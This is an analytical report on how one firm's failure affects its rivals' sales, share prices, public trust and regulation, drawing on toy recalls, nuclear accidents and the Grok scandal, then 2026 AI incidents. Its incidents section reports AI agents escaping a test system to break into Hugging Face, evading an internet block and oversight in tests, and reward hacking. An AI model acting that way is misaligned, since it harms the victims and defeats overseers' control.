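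Two of the recalls had opposite effects on rivals. RC2 recalled 1.7 million trains and accessories from the Thomas the Tank Engine range, and Mattel recalled 967,000 toys, many of them Dora the Explorer and *Sesame Street* figures. Other manufacturers had licences to sell Thomas or Dora toys. The table shows changes in Christmas sales between 2006 and 2007, again adjusted for sales early in the year.

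| Toys | Thomas recall by RC2 | Dora recall by Mattel |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling firm's toys of the same type and brand | −58.5% | −53% |
| Recalling firm's toys of the same type but other brands | a similar fall | about −38% |
| Rivals' toys of the same brand but other types | down more than 40% | up more than 40% |

Freedman and colleagues suggest that the brands' product ranges explain the difference. Most Thomas products are trains or train accessories, whoever makes them, and parents either suspected them all or couldn't remember which ones RC2 had recalled. Dora products included umbrellas, a toy kitchen and electronic learning toys, so a parent who had promised a child a Dora product could buy one of these instead of a figure. This compares only two cases, and other differences between the brands may have contributed.

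Publicity also seems to have mattered. After recalls that drew more than 100 newspaper articles, the manufacturer's sales of that type of toy fell by about 35%, while recalls with fewer than ten articles had no detectable effect. But all the most heavily covered recalls were Mattel's, so the drop could be due to publicity or to something particular to that company.

Investors distinguished between toy makers more than parents did. Between late May and the end of 2007, shares in listed toy makers with recalls fell 25.6%, while shares in those without fell 7.6%. Freedman and colleagues could not trace these losses to particular announcements, because 23 of the 25 recalls they examined had another recall in the 21-day window around them. When failures come this close together, an event study can hardly separate the effect of a firm's own bad news from the effect of its rivals'.

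### What decides whether rivals lose

Similarity to the failed firm can hurt a rival or help it. Freedman and colleagues describe two older studies of car recalls, in which buyers avoided the recalled model and cars of a similar size from other makers, but not the recalling firm's other cars. Thomas toys suffered in the same way. But AMD gained from Intel's delay because its chips could do the same job, and the restaurants most like Chipotle gained from its outbreak. A rival seems to lose when its product might have the same fault and to gain when it can meet the same need without the fault. Frontier developers sell products that do much the same things and make them with broadly similar methods. Outsiders can see that one chatbot resembles another, but they can't inspect how a developer trained its chatbot or what the developer did to prevent a failure. On balance, a disaster at one developer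 seems more likely to hurt the others than to help them.

Shared suppliers can spread the damage from one firm's disaster to its rivals. Bai and colleagues found that supply chain structure mattered most where dairy firms were less integrated with their suppliers and the links between them were fragmented. Buyers in such an industry can't easily rule out that a clean firm's next batch will come from a bad source. AI developers also rely on outside companies for computing and some of their training data. A failure at one of these suppliers could cast doubt on several developers at once, including any that were careful in their own work.

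Outsiders may also group firms by nationality. Buyers held Volkswagen's fraud against BMW, and importers held the use of melamine against Chinese dairies that hadn't used it. A disaster at a Chinese AI developer might therefore do most harm to other Chinese developers and send customers to American ones, and a disaster at an American developer might do the opposite. But the studies of both cases were designed to measure damage among firms from one country, so they are poor evidence that foreign firms escape blame.

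Market concentration, by contrast, suggests that rivals would gain. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a disaster at one of the largest would leave many customers looking for a new supplier and few rivals to share them. This is the bottom row of the first table, and it resembles the concentrated industries in which Lang and Stulz found that competitors gained, though only where firms had little debt. A developer that depends on investors for money to buy computing power is in some ways like a firm with heavy debts. It could win customers after a rival's disaster and still be worse off if investors became wary of the whole industry.

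How much a rival can gain also depends on where customers can go. In an October 2007 poll, 45% of American adults said they would avoid toys from China. But almost all infant and preschool toys sold in the United States were made there, and the share made elsewhere did not rise in 2007. Parents had little choice within the industry, and seem to have bought fewer toys and spent more on each. Importers of Chinese milk powder could switch suppliers more easily, because other countries also export milk.

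Customers can switch AI developers easily, which suggests that rivals would gain from one developer's disaster as long as customers still want AI. A person who distrusts one chatbot can open another within a minute, and a business can also change supplier, though it may need to test the new model and adapt its software. But many customers could instead go back to doing some of their work without AI, as they did a few years ago. People who fear AI but don't use it have no developer to switch from. If they put pressure on lawmakers, the resulting rules could burden every developer, much as Three Mile Island affected utilities that could not gain customers from it.

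Rivals should do best when the cause is specific to the failed firm, as Intel's manufacturing delay was, and worst when it is common practice, as buying toys from China was. But when Volkswagen cheated on its own, buyers also valued cars from other German firms less. They may have suspected that those firms cheated too, or just thought less of German engineering. To be spared, rivals therefore also need customers to believe that the cause is specific to the failed firm.

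The dairy firms that passed the Chinese government's inspection gained nothing from it, which is a bad sign for AI developers who hope that an audit will protect them. But foreign buyers may have trusted the government no more than they trusted the dairies. An auditor with its own reputation abroad might have persuaded them, and the smaller losses in better-informed countries give some reason to think so.

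An AI disaster could result from a fault common to many developers or from one peculiar to a single company. Customers would probably not know which at first, because the evidence would be in the developer's own records and an investigation could take months. Rivals might lose in the first weeks, when people suspect a common fault, and recover later if investigators blame one company's decisions. An event study that stops after five days would capture only the initial loss.

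## What the AI incidents of 2026 cost other AI developers

In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems, but there is little sign that one developer's failure cost another money. Share prices hardly moved when OpenAI admitted to the first break-in. They fell much more in September, after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, and again in November and December, for reasons that had little to do with safety. Polls show widespread distrust of AI companies, though much of it is older than the incidents. The evidence is too poor to rule out a moderate loss.

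### The incidents

In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a closed system in which the company was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. They took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face announced the break-in, and on 21 July OpenAI acknowledged that its models were behind it, Common Dreams reported. The damage to outsiders was small, although OpenAI called the episode an "unprecedented cyber incident". The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, but the only customer content they reached was five datasets connected with cybersecurity tests, according to News Anyway's *Citrini Research Tips Cybersecurity Stocks for the Agentic AI Era* (2026). Hugging Face found no harm to its customers' other models and datasets or to the software it distributes.

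Anthropic made its first disclosure on 30 July, and by late September it had reported several cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Asianet Newsable's *PANW, CRWD, ZS Lead Nasdaq-100 Gains* (2026) lists these cases alongside attempts by OpenAI's agents to enter government websites in the United States and Australia. In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models because an agent had got past a block on internet access. On 28 September it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which could sometimes evade human oversight in internal tests. *AI's trust collapse* (Pandey, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

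Two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had similar failures, so people who thought worse of both were partly right. This makes it hard to isolate the harm that one developer's failure did to the other. Anything Anthropic lost after 30 July could be a penalty for its own conduct, so only the nine days after OpenAI's admission could show harm to Anthropic from OpenAI's failure alone. Even then, outsiders had some reason to suspect Anthropic. OpenAI traced its agents' behaviour partly to *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by means its developers did not intend, and other developers train their models in broadly similar ways.

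Some commentators immediately generalised from OpenAI to other AI companies. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Institute, responded to OpenAI's admission by arguing that the government needed to see what "these AI companies" were building. His job is to argue for AI policy, so he may well have held this view before July. Other AI failures were also in the news. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue of harms involving AI, added 148 entries between May and July, or about 1.6 a day.

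### Share prices

The table compares five days on which investors had reason to sell AI shares. The figures come from different times of day, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Day | Safety news | Other news | Change in share prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July (close) | OpenAI's admission the day before | Company earnings, rising oil price | Nasdaq Composite −0.6%, chip index +0.4% |
| 14 September (early trading) | Calls to slow AI development | High bond yields | Nasdaq 100 −1.2%, chip index −5.1% |
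| Late September (before opening) | OpenAI's training pause | Report on Chinese purchases of Nvidia chips | Meta −3.2%, AMD −2.7%, Intel −3.9% |
| 12 November (before opening) | None in particular | Resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, election results | Nvidia −10.3%, AMD +2.0%, Broadcom +1.4% |
| 4 December (morning) | None in particular | Report that OpenAI's revenue had stalled | Nvidia −7.9%, AMD −7.9%, Broadcom −7.3% |

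The first full day of trading after OpenAI's admission was quiet. *Wall Street indices dip with technology earnings, rising oil in focus*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, attributed the day's movements to earnings and oil and did not mention the break-in. Investors may have thought the loss of five datasets was too small to matter, much as they ignored the American chemical accidents that hurt nobody. Alphabet, which owns Google and is the closest thing OpenAI has to a listed rival, fell 1.5%, but it was about to report its results and had delayed an important model, so its fall is weak evidence of contagion.

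Measuring share prices from a few days earlier would give a very different result, because AI shares fell sharply the week before, when Hugging Face announced the break-in. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) compared closing prices on 15 and 17 July and found that the Nasdaq 100 had fallen 3.1%, Alphabet 6.5% and Meta 5.2%. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, was studying the market's reaction to Kimi K3, a powerful Chinese model released on 16 July. He lists company earnings, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran as other possible causes, but not the break-in.

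Kimi K3 explains the pattern of losses better than the break-in at Hugging Face does, though the break-in might have contributed. The heaviest losers in Taboga's comparison were Zhipu AI, which fell 35.1%, and MiniMax, which fell 17.1%. Both are Chinese developers whose models compete with Kimi K3, so the arrival of a strong new competitor gave investors a particular reason to sell them, whereas the break-in did not.

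The fall on 14 September was more clearly connected to safety. Two days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay asking AI companies to slow down and warning that within six to twelve months AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed about slowing down. When trading resumed, shares in the chip makers Nvidia and Micron fell 3.6% and 6%, and shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell as much as 13.2%, according to The Korea Times' *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development*.

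Investors seem to have worried mainly that AI companies would buy less equipment. Steve Sosnick, a market analyst at Interactive Brokers, said that a slowdown and a "rethink of AI spending" would affect the economy and important parts of the stock market. Stephan and Kurschat (2026) also explain in a German market report, *KI-Euphorie bekommt Dämpfer*, that investors equated slower development with less investment in data centres. If so, investors penalised the prospect of caution more heavily than the break-in that helped prompt it. That would weaken the case that shared reputation makes firms safer. However, the companies that lost most on 14 September were suppliers, and a chip maker's share price puts only indirect pressure on an AI developer.

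The losses didn't last. Stephan and Kurschat also report that enthusiasm for Meta's AI assistant Muse brought investors back to AI shares a week later. Shares fell again after OpenAI's training pause in late September, but a report that China might let its companies buy certain Nvidia chips was also unsettling investors at the time. The Nasdaq then set a record on 6 October. AI shares might have risen even higher without the incidents, but there is no sign that investors had given up on the industry.

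The slump in November had several causes. The Democrats won the midterm elections, and investors feared that tighter regulation would slow the building of data centres. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, then resigned amid a scandal about his personal life. Nvidia's shares lost nearly a quarter of their value between late October and 14 November. Neither the scandal nor the resignation was a failure of AI safety, but some voters may have turned against AI partly because of the incidents. If they did, leaving out the election's effect as "political news" would understate the cost of the incidents.

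Huang's resignation is an unusually clear example of a competitive effect. Nvidia fell 10.3% in premarket trading on 12 November, while AMD and Broadcom, which also make AI chips, rose 2% and 1.4%. Investors expected them to benefit from Nvidia's trouble, according to Khaleej Times' *Global AI stocks sink as Nvidia CEO's exit deepens sector selloff* (2026). A scandal about one executive was not evidence of a problem with his competitors' chips, and customers who wanted to leave Nvidia could buy from them instead. Companies that depended on Nvidia did worse. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and is backed by Nvidia, fell 13.6% after rising more than 27% the day before.

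On 4 December, shares in AMD and Broadcom fell almost as far as Nvidia's on news that OpenAI, one of the world's largest buyers of computing power, had stopped growing. This threatened demand for everyone's chips. The same companies can therefore gain from a rival's trouble one month and suffer with it the next, depending on what the news reveals about the whole industry.

### Public trust

The best test of damage to public trust would be to poll the same people about each AI company before and after 21 July. The available polls are much weaker tests, because most cover AI in general or AI companies as a group, and most of those taken after July have no results from shortly before it for comparison.

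In June 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults, and 52% said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the figure was 37% in 2021. Concern was therefore rising by about three percentage points a year before the break-in became public. At that rate, it would rise by about one point between June and October even without any incidents, so a later poll would have to find a much larger rise to show that the incidents had an effect.

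Navigator Research asked Americans the same question in two successive months, both after July. In September, 42% had a favourable view of AI and 51% an unfavourable one. Between 1 and 5 October, 46% were favourable and 45% unfavourable, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026). Net favourability thus rose by ten points just after OpenAI paused its training and cancelled a model. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, chance alone could easily produce a change of up to about eight points, so the real improvement may have been small. Still, a serious collapse of trust in late September should have lowered net favourability.

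Other polls show how unpopular AI had become by the autumn, but they can't show when opinion worsened. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH) reports an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post in which 57% of Americans called AI bad for society and 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. Hacking worried more people than job losses (65%) or human extinction (33%). It may have worried people just as much in the spring, before the summer's break-ins. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. It also found that wording makes a considerable difference, so two polls with different wording can't reliably show a change in opinion. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% took it and only 9% said that they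 were more excited than concerned.

In an August poll, CNBC asked Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted seven technology executives to expand the use of AI responsibly. More than two-thirds distrusted each of the seven, according to Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026). The list included Altman, whose company had caused the best-known incident, but also Amodei and Google's Sundar Pichai. It also included Alex Karp of Palantir and Huang of Nvidia, though neither company is chiefly known for developing chatbots.

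This might be contagion, since respondents distrusted executives whose companies had no part in the attack on Hugging Face. But respondents may have distrusted all seven executives before July. Amodei wrote that ordinary people don't trust companies, governments or the technology industry, and that the causes "go back decades". An industry with a bad reputation also has less to lose, because one more disaster only confirms what people already believe.

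Other polls asked about AI companies as a group, as the 2023 survey of trust in "AI companies" had. In November, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked Americans for a single rating of the leaders of "major AI companies". In Britain, YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most people had a negative opinion of AI firms, though tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular.

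People can also dislike AI and keep using it. In the October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, half of Americans called AI good for them personally, but only 42% called it good for society. Navigator Research found that more Americans used AI every week than viewed it favourably. A loss of public trust may therefore lead people to vote against AI long before it affects sales.

### Customers

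If the incidents drove customers from OpenAI to its rivals, OpenAI should have lost revenue and its rivals' revenue should have grown faster. If customers stopped using AI, all the developers should have lost revenue. The only detailed figures on this are for OpenAI, and they conflict.

In late September, Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. In December, the Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November. According to NDTV Profit's summary of the Journal report, that figure was broadly unchanged from two months earlier. The two reports therefore disagree about OpenAI's revenue at the end of September, and the $20 billion difference between them doesn't show that revenue fell over the next two months.

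They may have measured different things. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, while some companies include signed contracts in annual recurring revenue before they are paid. The Journal's figures are more useful because they compare the same measure at two dates. They suggest that OpenAI's growth stopped in the autumn, leaving it nearly 20% below its target for the quarter, which must have been about $62 billion.

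The timing doesn't fit a simple loss of trust after July. In mid-August, other reports put OpenAI's revenue at just over $40 billion, so revenue seems to have kept growing for at least several weeks after the admission. The Journal attributed much of the later slowdown to the disappointing debut of a new model, GPT-6.2. Safety could have contributed indirectly, because OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour in tests and may have lost sales because it had no strong new model to offer in October. Those lost sales would be a cost of unsafe models, but the cost would fall on OpenAI alone and help its competitors.

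No matching figures show whether Anthropic or Google gained the business. A few signs suggest that customers had not abandoned AI. Taboga reports that Moonshot AI had so many new customers after releasing Kimi K3 that it temporarily stopped accepting subscriptions. Muse was popular enough in September to lift AI shares. But both products were new, and people may have signed up out of curiosity rather than distrust of OpenAI.

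The clearest winners were companies that sell protection against cyberattacks. The Daily Upside's *Cybersecurity Stocks Soar Amid Mounting Concern Over AI Hacks* reported in September that a group of cybersecurity shares chosen by Goldman Sachs had roughly doubled since early April. By 30 October, a fund that invests in such companies had gained nearly 40% over the year, compared with about 11% for the Nasdaq 100, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWD, PANW, OKTA Stocks Have Doubled This Year* (2026). According to IBM data cited there, 85% of organisations planned to spend more on security after learning what the most capable AI models could do. Customers who fear AI agents may keep using them and buy better defences.

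The incidents can explain only part of these gains. The rise began when Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, months before July. Palo Alto Networks, one of the largest security companies, was up 95% for the year by early August and 99% by the end of October, so its shares rose only about 2% between those dates, despite many new disclosures. On 28 September, Palo Alto Networks rose 4.6% while technology shares in general fell, but Nvidia had also announced a safety project for AI agents with Palo Alto Networks among its partners.

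### Capital

In September, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, citing safety concerns. Anthropic went ahead with its own public offering, which it expected in October, and was in talks with Nvidia about a large early investment. By mid-November, according to Pandey, investors expected Anthropic's valuation to be about $600 billion lower than they had envisioned a few months before.

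This is the largest reported loss for a rival of OpenAI. But the higher figure was a hoped-for valuation that no one had paid. The drop also came after Anthropic's own security incidents, the election and the start of Nvidia's troubles, any of which could have made investors more cautious. If investors had simply wanted to avoid OpenAI, Anthropic should have benefited as the obvious alternative for people who wanted to own part of a frontier developer. The lower valuation suggests that investors were worried about the industry or Anthropic itself, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's failures caused that worry.

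OpenAI's reason for postponing is also unclear. Altman's explanation implies that OpenAI accepted a financial cost for safety. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, dismissed the warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic as "hype and puffery" meant to hide slowing growth. The later report of flat revenue makes his suspicion more plausible. But OpenAI seems to have been growing when Altman announced the postponement, and it could have had both reasons for the delay.

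### Earlier studies of AI failures

Before 2026, researchers had begun to study how AI failures affect share prices, but mostly at companies that use AI. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) is an event study of 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. The failures reduced the companies' value, and small companies lost more than large ones. Accuracy failures did the most damage, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. Recent failures cost companies more than older ones, so investors may be taking AI failures more seriously. Song and colleagues did not report how the failures affected competitors.

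In *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) looked for a spillover from AI incidents at five American financial firms. The firms' cumulative abnormal returns averaged −21.04%, while the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. If the industry's loss was a spillover, it was about 160 times smaller, in percentage terms, than the five firms' average loss.

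Even this small effect may not be a spillover. If the industry average included the five firms, a firm that made up just 0.6% of the industry's value could produce the whole 0.13% by falling 21%, even if its rivals lost nothing. The effect could also be due to chance. Suppose that the industry's abnormal return typically varies by 0.5% a day, and that there was one incident at each firm. The average over five separate three-day periods would then typically vary by about 0.4% (0.5% × √3 / √5), three times the reported effect. And with only five firms, one very large loss could account for much of the −21%.

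The Hugging Face attack was a cyber incident, so studies of ordinary cyberattacks are also relevant. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024) examined incidents at 119 listed North American firms between 2012 and 2022. The firms' shares lost 0.89% on average over three days. This loss was highly statistically significant by the usual calculation, but was no longer significant after adjusting for two problems. Share prices become more volatile around an incident, which makes large movements more likely by chance. The firms' returns also move together, so each one provides less new information than it seems to.

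The second problem is especially bad for anyone studying spillovers. If *n* shares have abnormal returns with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent shares. With a correlation of 0.6, ten AI shares are worth about one and a half. When all ten fall on the same day, as many did on 14 September, a researcher has seen little more than one event. Contagion itself makes shares move together, so the stronger it is, the more a simple calculation exaggerates the certainty of the result.

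Celeny and colleagues did find significant losses in some groups. Data breaches cost firms 1.3% on average, and incidents at healthcare firms cost 5.21%. Hugging Face lost control of some data, but a different firm caused the incident. The 2024 study covers only the victims of attacks, so it doesn't directly show how investors would react to a developer whose own agents were the attackers, or to that developer's competitors.

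### Why the losses are hard to measure

Even an index of the whole market is a poor baseline for an event study of AI news, because AI shares now make up a large part of it. Suppose safety news takes 3% off every AI share and leaves all other shares unchanged, and one of the AI shares has a beta of 1.5 and an alpha of zero. The measured loss on that share then depends on how much of the index is AI shares.

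| AI shares in the index | Change in the index | Expected return of the AI share | Measured abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | −3.0% |
| 20% | −0.6% | −0.9% | −2.1% |
| 40% | −1.2% | −1.8% | −1.2% |

The true loss is 3% in each row, but the method's estimate in the last row is less than half of that. Johannesson and colleagues suggest leaving affected companies out of the index or examining prices within the day. Examining prices within the day might work for OpenAI's admission, because a researcher could compare prices just before and just after it. Leaving out affected companies is harder, because AI news can affect many industries. For example, shares in the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell when Anthropic introduced a tool for legal work in February 2026.

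The companies of most interest had no listed shares when OpenAI admitted to the break-in, but traders on some cryptocurrency exchanges could bet on the future share prices of OpenAI and Anthropic. Taboga used these contracts to estimate that OpenAI fell 5.0% and Anthropic 1.8% when Kimi K3 appeared. The same contracts could show whether Anthropic gained or lost in the nine days between OpenAI's admission and Anthropic's own. But few people trade the contracts, and Taboga warns that their prices may contain limited information.

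News coverage can mislead as a measure of spillovers when reliable prices are unavailable. Wang and Laufer (2025), in *Managing spillover crises in the age of generative AI*, describe several cases in which an AI failure at one organisation brought scrutiny to others. In one, a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was involved in an accident that seriously injured a pedestrian. Wang and Laufer write that cities then suspended approvals for other operators and that the share prices of Waymo and Zoox dropped. But Waymo belongs to Alphabet and Zoox to Amazon, and neither has its own share price. The suspended approvals are better evidence of contagion, because withholding a permit from a competitor harms it whether or not its shares are traded.

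The share prices of parent companies and investors are a poor measure of what an incident costs AI developers. Alphabet earns most of its money from other businesses, so even a large loss at its AI laboratory might barely affect its share price. Alphabet also has a stake in Anthropic, and Amazon has stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI. If a disaster at OpenAI drove its customers to Anthropic, Amazon would lose on one investment and gain on the other, and its share price might not move.

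## How one firm's failure becomes law for all

An AI developer that keeps its customers and investors after a rival's disaster can still suffer if lawmakers respond with rules for the whole industry. Governments did this in nuclear power, as did the European Union after people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. But an accident often speeds up a rule that lawmakers were already considering, and sometimes officials punish only the firm at fault. In 2023, for example, California stopped one operator of driverless taxis and let its main competitor keep operating.

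### Why officials punish by category

Officials may make one rule for everyone because they can't tell which firms are to blame, as with the Superfund fee on all chemical producers, or because one rule is easier to administer than many. A common policy also leaves less room for corruption, as Barnett and King mention, because officials can't take bribes for exceptions they have no power to grant.

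Officials also don't bear all the costs of a common rule. Suppose a regulator oversees ten firms, six of which are already careful. Examining a firm closely enough to write rules for it costs the regulator $2 million, or $20 million for all ten. A common rule costs the regulator almost nothing extra, but it makes each careful firm spend $5 million on precautions it doesn't need, or $30 million in total. Individual rules would be cheaper overall, but a regulator with a tight budget will prefer the common rule because the careful firms pay for it. Fear of blame also pushes officials toward a common rule, because people will question an exemption if the exempted firm later has a disaster, but few will notice an unnecessary precaution.

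With only a handful of frontier developers, examining each one should be cheaper than examining every chemical producer. Finding officials who can do it is the harder problem. Just Security warned in 2025 that a reported plan to dismiss 500 people from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which housed the government's AI Safety Institute, would gut its AI expertise. Without such people, a government has to apply the same rules to every developer or rely on what developers tell it.

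A crisis can also change how officials treat later, smaller failures. Barnett and King give the example of American airlines after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Minor security breaches that would once have gone unnoticed made the news, and the public demanded stricter checks, which raised costs for every airline.

### Nuclear power after two accidents

After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, President Carter appointed a commission to investigate. In October the commission blamed poor training, badly designed control rooms and the attitudes of the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 1980 the regulator turned these lessons into an action plan named after the accident. Power companies across the country had to improve their training, review their control rooms and prepare evacuation plans for the area within about ten miles of a reactor, even if their reactors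 came from a different manufacturer than the one at Three Mile Island. The regulator gave the accident as its reason, so there is little doubt that it led to the new requirements.

It is much less clear that the accident ended reactor construction in the United States. Just Security cites a statistical analysis that associates Three Mile Island with a 72% decline in reactor construction worldwide, but American orders had fallen by roughly 95% before the accident. Power companies ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, four in 1975 and two in 1978. After the 1973 oil crisis, demand for electricity had grown more slowly than they expected, while interest rates and construction costs had risen. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. The new rules made unfinished reactors more expensive and probably contributed to some of these cancellations.

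Barnett and King wrote in 2008 that American regulators had approved no new nuclear plants since the Three Mile Island accident. This was true of new construction, but dozens of reactors already under way opened in the 1980s and 1990s. Regulators approved two new reactors in Georgia in 2012, a year after the Fukushima disaster.

That disaster was at Fukushima in Japan, where a tsunami cut off power to a plant's cooling systems and three reactors melted down. Japan gradually shut all its reactors, replaced its regulator and made every operator meet stricter standards before restarting. In 2012 the American regulator also ordered every reactor in the United States to have backup equipment for such an emergency, although no American company had run the Fukushima plant.

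Germany went further and closed all 17 of its reactors, eight of them in 2011 and the last in 2023. But it had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before Fukushima. The accident made her return to a policy that much of the country already wanted. China stopped approving new reactors for a time and started again in 2012. The same accident had very different results in countries with different politics, so it's risky to use the German case to predict how governments would respond to an AI disaster.

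### Grok and the European ban

In the winter of 2025–26, many people on the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to digitally undress other people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, according to 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026). One set of fake images showed Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini. X announced restrictions in January.

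The European Union was already revising its main AI law, the AI Act, after the European Commission proposed simplifying it. In March, the European Parliament added a ban on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent. Parliament and the member states agreed on the revision on 7 May. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* describes the ban as following "in the wake of the Grok scandal". The ban took effect on 2 December, eleven months after the scandal.

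There is good evidence that the Grok scandal got the ban into this particular law. The timing fits, and the rest of the revision was meant to make compliance easier, so a new prohibition needed a special reason. But Parliament had called for action against "nudifying" apps in November 2025, the month before the scandal began. There were also many other offenders, as 444 cites research on 181 nudifying websites that together attracted more than 40 million visitors in an average month that winter. The EU might well have banned these apps anyway, perhaps a few years later.

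The ban affects far more companies than the one that caused the scandal. It covers systems that developers sell without reasonable safeguards as well as those designed to make such images (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). An ordinary image generator could therefore break the law. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

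But a developer that already blocked such images has little to change. The rule may even help it by forcing competitors to pay for safeguards it already has. An industry-wide rule therefore does not always penalize every firm. A careful firm has the most to lose from rules that ignore what it already does, such as a flat fee or a moratorium.

Enforcement has been slow. On the first day of the ban, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still available, and Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the regulators meant to act against them, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Developers will have less reason to worry about a rival's scandal if they expect the resulting law to go unenforced.

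### Chatbots and teenagers' deaths

In October 2024, the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who had died by suicide, sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional companions. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide and helped him plan it. In September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use their chatbots. In October, California passed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to regularly remind children that they are talking to a machine. People harmed by a violation can sue.

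Setzer's death probably had some influence on the California law. His mother campaigned for the bill, which a state senator introduced three months after she sued. The case against OpenAI came seven months after the bill, so it can't have prompted it, but it may have helped persuade the governor to sign. The day he signed, he also vetoed a stricter bill that could have kept many companion chatbots away from children. The deaths created pressure for some kind of law, but lawmakers and companies still argued about what it should contain.

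The timing of the FTC's orders, about two weeks after the suit against OpenAI, is poor evidence that one firm's failure brought scrutiny on the others. Reuters had also reported in August that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. The orders went to Meta, Snap and xAI as well as to the companies that the two families had sued. It is hard to say which of these firms received orders because of their own failures and which because of others'.

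### The break-ins and the new Congress

The FTC opened a second and broader investigation of AI companies in 2026. It took its first steps before OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face, according to a person quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, so the attack was not the cause. But the break-ins seem to have affected what the FTC looked for. It subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents, as well as marketing and privacy, and planned to send demands to other AI companies later, Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports. Anthropic had disclosed its own break-ins by then, so its subpoena is weak evidence that one firm's failure affects how regulators treat others. The demands to other companies would be better evidence.

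In October, Democratic leaders of House committees asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security and to report any cases of their AI doing things its designers had not intended, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). They asked Meta, Google and SpaceX even though those companies had no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Answering is a small burden for the companies, but it could reveal failures they would have preferred to keep private, and those could become an argument for a law.

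Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and plan several such laws for 2027. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wants to have independent experts test leading models and to make clear that companies are liable when their AI causes harm. She is also rewriting an earlier bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require audits of AI systems that help build their successors and more reporting of safety incidents, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Other proposals would require a "kill switch" or ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence.

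The break-ins helped make these ideas popular, but their influence is hard to separate from that of the chief executives' own warnings, the cost of electricity and the election. The FRONTIER Act existed before the rewrite, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear agreement in Congress on which ideas should become law. So far there is evidence that the incidents changed the agenda, but not that they changed federal law.

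Investors and politicians can react very differently to the same scandal. Suppose the chief executive of a leading AI chipmaker resigned over personal misconduct. Shares in a competing chipmaker might rise, while politicians might treat the conduct as typical of the industry and cite it as a reason to regulate. The scandal might also increase support for a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. Such a ban would apply to the competitor too, so it could gain customers from its rival's trouble and then lose a whole market because of it.

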